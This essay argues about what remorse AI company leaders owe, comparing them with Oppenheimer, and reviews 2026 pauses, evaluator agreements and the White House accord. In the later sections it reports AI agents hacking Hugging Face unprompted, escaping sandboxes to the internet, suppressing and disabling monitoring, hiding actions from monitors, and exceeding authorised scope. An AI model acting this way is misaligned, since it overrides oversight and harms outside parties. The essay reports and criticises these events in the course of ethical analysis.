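When Oppenheimer spoke of sin in 1947, the bombs had already destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI leaders mostly talk about a catastrophe that may never happen. They have some real harms to answer for, such as the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, but these are very small compared with Hiroshima. AI leaders therefore have less to be sorry for than Oppenheimer did, and they can still prevent more harm than he could.

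The bomb also did what its makers designed it to do, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful tools and would regard mass death as the worst possible failure. This counts in their favour, since we usually blame people less for harm they risk than for harm they intend. But someone who has warned of a risk cannot later say he did not foresee it. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta pointed out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

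Truman, who gave the order to use the bomb, could tell Oppenheimer that the blood was on someone else's hands. Hardly anyone could say this to the heads of AI companies, who make many more of the decisions themselves. AI agents can even do harm that nobody ordered. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's system as breaking into Hugging Face on its own. When nobody gave the order, the responsibility falls on whoever built the system and ran the test.

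The problem of many hands also arises between companies, because several rivals are building AI. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to the lawsuit by saying that it singled out his company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He may be right about the other labs, but he was spreading the fault across a profession, much as Oppenheimer did with "the physicists". Inside the companies, ordinary developers have less power than their bosses, and they have many ready excuses. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article in *AI and Society*, finds evidence that developers do feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover, but lack a strong professional community to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny.

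Finally, Oppenheimer had no financial stake in the bomb, while many AI leaders and their staff stand to become very rich. A person who profits from a decision is a worse judge of it, though the profit does not make the decision wrong. Profit also raises the question of whether he should give the money back. Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the practices he considers risky.

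### Whether remorse makes sense before any harm

Suppose a man drives home drunk and hits nobody. The next morning he remembers children playing beside the road and is horrified. Although he was lucky that nobody was hurt, he has good reason for remorse, because he had no right to expose those children to that danger.

Remorse for imposing a risk is appropriate when the risk is large compared with what the people exposed to it stand to gain, or when they had no say in it. Everybody imposes some risks on others. Even a careful, sober driver has some chance of killing a pedestrian, but we do not expect her to feel remorse after every drive, because the risk is tiny, most pedestrians benefit from a world with cars in it, and they have some say over the rules of the road.

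By their own account, some AI leaders are taking a risk closer in size to the drunk driver's. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. His estimate covers the whole field, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the risk to Anthropic, but even a small share would be enormous. AI leaders are more like the careful driver in the benefits they hope to bring, if other people receive them.

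Before the Trinity test, some scientists at Los Alamos worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life. In *Principles for the AGI race*, Saunders writes that calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that this would not happen. He could have accepted the test on that evidence, but he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would probably have been too high. If the scientists had gone ahead on a hunch, they would have done something terrible to everyone alive, even though the atmosphere did not ignite.

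AI companies cannot do a calculation like that. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might have, from mathematical proof down to "vibes", and thinks the top two kinds are probably out of reach for AI. He puts near the bottom the case where developers have stopped a system's particular dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause. He calls this unacceptable when the result could be catastrophic, because the developers cannot know how many similar problems remain.

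Remorse is also harder to believe when the person is still imposing the risk. Suppose a woman keeps explosives in her flat and, when the neighbours find out, tells them she is terribly sorry but leaves the explosives where they are. They would not believe her unless she could convince them that moving the explosives would be more dangerous than leaving them. An AI leader who regrets the danger and keeps building needs a similar explanation of why stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

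### The race defence

The usual explanation is that if we stop, someone worse will lead. In Saunders's definition of this reasoning, Alice is racing Bob when she does something that would otherwise be bad for others, and justifies it by saying that it helps her win and that the world is better off if she wins than if Bob does. He thinks this describes any Western AI lab whose staff would prefer the whole field to go more slowly.

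The defence has five premises:

1. If we stop, other companies will build equally powerful AI about as soon.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. By staying in front, we can make AI safer than it would otherwise be.
4. We remove more danger in this way than we add by building our own systems and speeding up the race.
5. Nothing else we could do would reduce the danger more.

If all five are true, the company should probably keep building.

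The first premise is plausible for any single company. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would presumably carry on. But every company can say this about the others, and governments say it too. According to Axios, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." When everyone keeps going because everyone else will, the premise is true only because they all act on it. A leader who found this tragic would try to make the premise false, for instance by promising to stop if named rivals stopped too. Saunders thinks such offers are worth making even when they will probably fail, because negotiating takes few resources compared with racing.

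Every company can also claim to be the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. Saunders believes some labs would be more responsible than others, but he is unsure how large the difference is and thinks it could change. He also warns against "racing your own shadow", or assuming that a rival is close without checking. A competitor just behind you may be there only because it copies you, and might not be able to overtake you. The Manhattan Project was slow to check, and he thinks it might have learned sooner that Hitler was nowhere near a bomb.

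Anthropic can offer some evidence for the third premise. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that when Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. Anthropic might not have had that effect if nobody had been trying to keep up with it.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and nobody has measured whether the good example outweighs that acceleration. An executive who sees his own safety team every day but not the research his success inspires elsewhere will tend to overestimate the good he does.

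The fifth premise often goes unstated because the defence presents only two options, leading the race or shutting down. Saunders agrees that shutting down would be unrealistic and would not help. But he suggests a company could stop trying to make its models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable and useful. It would keep its customers, its researchers and some of its influence, although it would probably lose its lead.

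The whole argument can be unlikely even if each premise sounds reasonable. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are not actually independent, and a company could have other reasons to continue if one of them failed, but the defence is still not obvious.

### An example with invented numbers

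All the figures here are invented. Northgate is an imaginary AI company, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Northgate drops out and its rivals carry on** | 12% |
| **Northgate takes part and makes AI safer** | 10% |
| **Northgate takes part and makes the race worse** | 13% |
| **All the companies slow down together** | 4% |

Suppose first that taking part lowers the chance from 12% to 10%. That saves 20 million lives on average, so Northgate should take part if it cannot bring about the joint slowdown.

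Northgate's leaders may still have reason to feel guilty, even though everyone in the world is safer than if the company had dropped out, because nobody asked the people exposed to its systems. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking him wrongs the patient, even if the operation improves his chances. Northgate's leaders do have a better defense than anyone could give for Hiroshima, since the bomb did not make the children who died there safer.

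Suppose also that 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points come from Northgate's own systems and 6 from its rivals'. If a Northgate system causes the catastrophe, its leaders could not simply tell the survivors that a rival would have been more likely to cause it. And although 10% is better than 12%, a joint slowdown would have reduced the total risk to 4%, and Northgate is one of the companies preventing that by racing. So taking part leaves a moral remainder. Northgate owes people the truth about the danger, a say in decisions about it, and a serious effort to reach the joint slowdown.

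Now suppose that taking part raises the chance to 13%. Northgate is then adding 10 million deaths on average, with no greater good to offset them, so the race defence fails. If the leaders knew this, or could have found out, they are plainly guilty and ought to stop.

Nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 13% chance in a case like this. Let *p* be the probability that taking part lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and 1 − *p* the probability that it raises the risk by 1 point. The expected change in risk is −2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 3*p*, which is negative whenever *p* is above one third. A leader who was 40% sure that he was helping could therefore claim that carrying on reduced the expected risk.

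That standard is too lenient for someone risking other people's lives. Saunders thinks the expected benefits should be much larger than the expected harms, perhaps ten times larger, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. On that rule, 2*p* has to be at least 10(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be at least 83%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about how an AI company affects its rivals. Saunders also wants people with no stake in the answer to review the case, and the head of Northgate has a very large stake.

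### What a remorseful leader would do

Oppenheimer would not meet the following standard in full. It includes things he did well, such as risking his influence in 1949, and things that his public statements lacked. AI leaders with comparable remorse would:

1. name their own decisions and the reasons for them, instead of talking about "the industry" or "mistakes".
2. speak to the people exposed to the danger, starting with anyone they have already harmed.
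3. accept a cost that someone who was only acting sorry would avoid.
4. give outsiders the power to check the work and, when it is dangerous enough, to stop it.
5. repair the harm they have already done, by telling the victims promptly, compensating them and fixing the cause.
6. not use the confession as a credential.

Here is an invented example of such a statement: "In March I approved a training run after our monitoring team told me they could not follow what the agents were doing. I was afraid a competitor would get there first. I exposed people outside this company to a danger they had not agreed to, and I should have waited. The team's warning is on our website. We will not start another run like it until the outside evaluators are satisfied with the monitoring."

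A leader who thought the training run was justified could not honestly say he should have waited, but he could still say everything else and explain what he thought would have happened if he had delayed.

AI leaders can easily meet the third requirement with other people's money, because shareholders bear most of the cost when a company pays a settlement. To bear some of it personally, a chief executive could give up pay or shares, or accept a rule requiring their removal if the company broke its promises.

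Being able to check a company's work is also very different from being able to stop it. A food inspector who can only write reports has to rely on the restaurant's owner to throw out bad meat. The reports are still useful, because customers can read them and eat elsewhere. But people exposed to a dangerous AI system can't avoid it by choosing another company's product, so for the most serious risks, someone outside the company needs to be able to halt the work.

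The sixth requirement, that a leader not profit from his confession, is the easiest to break without noticing. A leader who speaks openly about danger gives people a reason to take it seriously. He breaks the requirement if he then cites his openness as a reason for customers to buy from him or for governments to want him in front. Everyone who believes the race defence is tempted to do this, because the defence depends on being more responsible than one's rivals.

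### Pauses and shelved models

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more powerful. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

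In effect, Anthropic wrote the race defence into its rules. The change is defensible on its own terms, and Saunders includes a big enough lead among the conditions under which a company should stop racing. But the old pledge would have bound Anthropic when stopping required a large sacrifice, and a pledge that lapses at that point gives the public very little. The change is also the clearest case in 2026 of a company reducing the sacrifice it had agreed to make.

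Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work later in the year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

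OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of their closed environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found and restarted training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route they could exploit with more effort.

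This was real repair, and even an 11-day pause is a sacrifice in a close race. But OpenAI apparently judged for itself when the repairs were good enough, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also met its minimum obligation to more than 100 organisations by telling them about unauthorised activity by its agents.

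OpenAI seems to have made a larger sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A company that cared only about revenue might have released it with a warning.

However, an unreleased model can still do harm. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Outsiders cannot say how much danger the decision removed without knowing what OpenAI does with GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

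### Letting evaluators in

The promises about evaluators matter more than the pauses because they involve giving some power away. Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility". This was worth saying, since a company could easily use an evaluator's approval as an excuse when something goes wrong.

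Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in continued adoption. METR, a nonprofit, is a more convincing choice. One month after Amodei made his promise, Anthropic had begun to keep it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive the kind of access an employee has and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

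"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established procedure, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He still preferred the arrangement to having none.

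OpenAI took until 16 November to announce agreements with four groups, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce is spending six weeks on site to find out whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

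These are serious projects, but they fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

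The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know where the gaps are. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits essential to the agreement.

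Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Altman would have been more honest if he had said that he promised too much and explained why.

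Under the terms Apollo and Mowshowitz describe, evaluators can investigate and report but cannot stop a training run. Anthropic likewise describes METR's job as assessing risks and publishing results. The companies have therefore met part of the fourth requirement, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits each company to four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

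Nobody can enforce the accord's commitments. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not specify what the auditor has to test. Trump called it "morally binding". Any sincere promise is morally binding, and a company that broke this one would wrong the people who relied on it.

When the companies met officials on 3 December, two months after the ceremony, the accord had mostly produced a timetable, and the main deadlines were still ahead. The companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

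These pauses, contracts and accords do little to meet the first two requirements. A company policy can reduce a danger without anyone saying who created it, and most people exposed to that danger will never read an agreement between OpenAI and Apollo. The apologies over Tumbler Ridge and the Australian break-in were more direct, but they concerned particular failures. No leader has yet explained to the public, decision by decision, why he exposed them to the larger risk he describes.

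### Whether admissions are too dangerous to make

A company's lawyers would object to nearly everything on the list, because an admission can become evidence in court. California's lawsuit shows that their fear is reasonable. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. He also cited its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If regulators use every honest report against the company that published it, other companies may publish less.

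Silence is also risky, though. Bonta also accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and OpenAI defended itself partly by pointing to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. The disclosures that helped the state sue may also help the company show that it acted responsibly afterwards.

AI leaders still have obligations to the people they harm, even when acknowledging those obligations is risky. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by shielding those who promptly report safety problems from some penalties, while still letting victims claim compensation. Complete protection would be a mistake, because an admission that carries no risk is weak evidence of sincerity.

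### Whether resigning makes things worse

Another objection is that remorseful people will resign and leave the work to colleagues who worry less. This could easily happen. If a tenth of a company's researchers are very worried about safety and they all leave, the company may become more reckless without slowing down much.

But nothing on the list requires leaders to resign, and they are better placed than anyone else to name their decisions and let evaluators in. The objection is much stronger for a junior safety researcher than for a chief executive, who can change what the company does without leaving.

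People who stay to make a company safer also need a way to tell whether they are succeeding. Saunders lists warning signs, such as the company keeping important information from employees, or nobody correcting its bad decisions. Employees who want to stay may also be dismissed. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, at about the beginning of October. They say that the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the three also warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. Staff who are afraid to speak cannot do the safety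 work that was supposed to justify staying.

### Whether penance distracts from law

The most serious objection is that while the public discusses whether Altman or Amodei is sincere, legislators may put off writing rules that would bind both of them and any successor who feels no guilt. The White House accord makes this worry more pressing. Trump described its approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and companies that have just promised to police themselves can tell Congress that a law is unnecessary.

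A law is better than a leader's remorse in almost every way. It applies to careless companies as well as careful ones, stays in force when a chief executive leaves, and removes much of the excuse that a rival would carry on if one company stopped. It would not bind companies in other countries, so it would not end the race by itself, but a government that controls its own companies can offer to restrain them when it negotiates with other governments.

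Remorse competes with law only when it takes the form of speeches and voluntary promises. A leader who wants outsiders to be able to stop the work should want the law to give them that power, because he could withdraw any other kind. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, and the executives who signed it could ask for that.

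AI leaders could also look at what their lobbyists are doing. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. But if Alex Bores is right that it has fought compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Altman could show more remorse by supporting the Massachusetts proposal than by apologising again.
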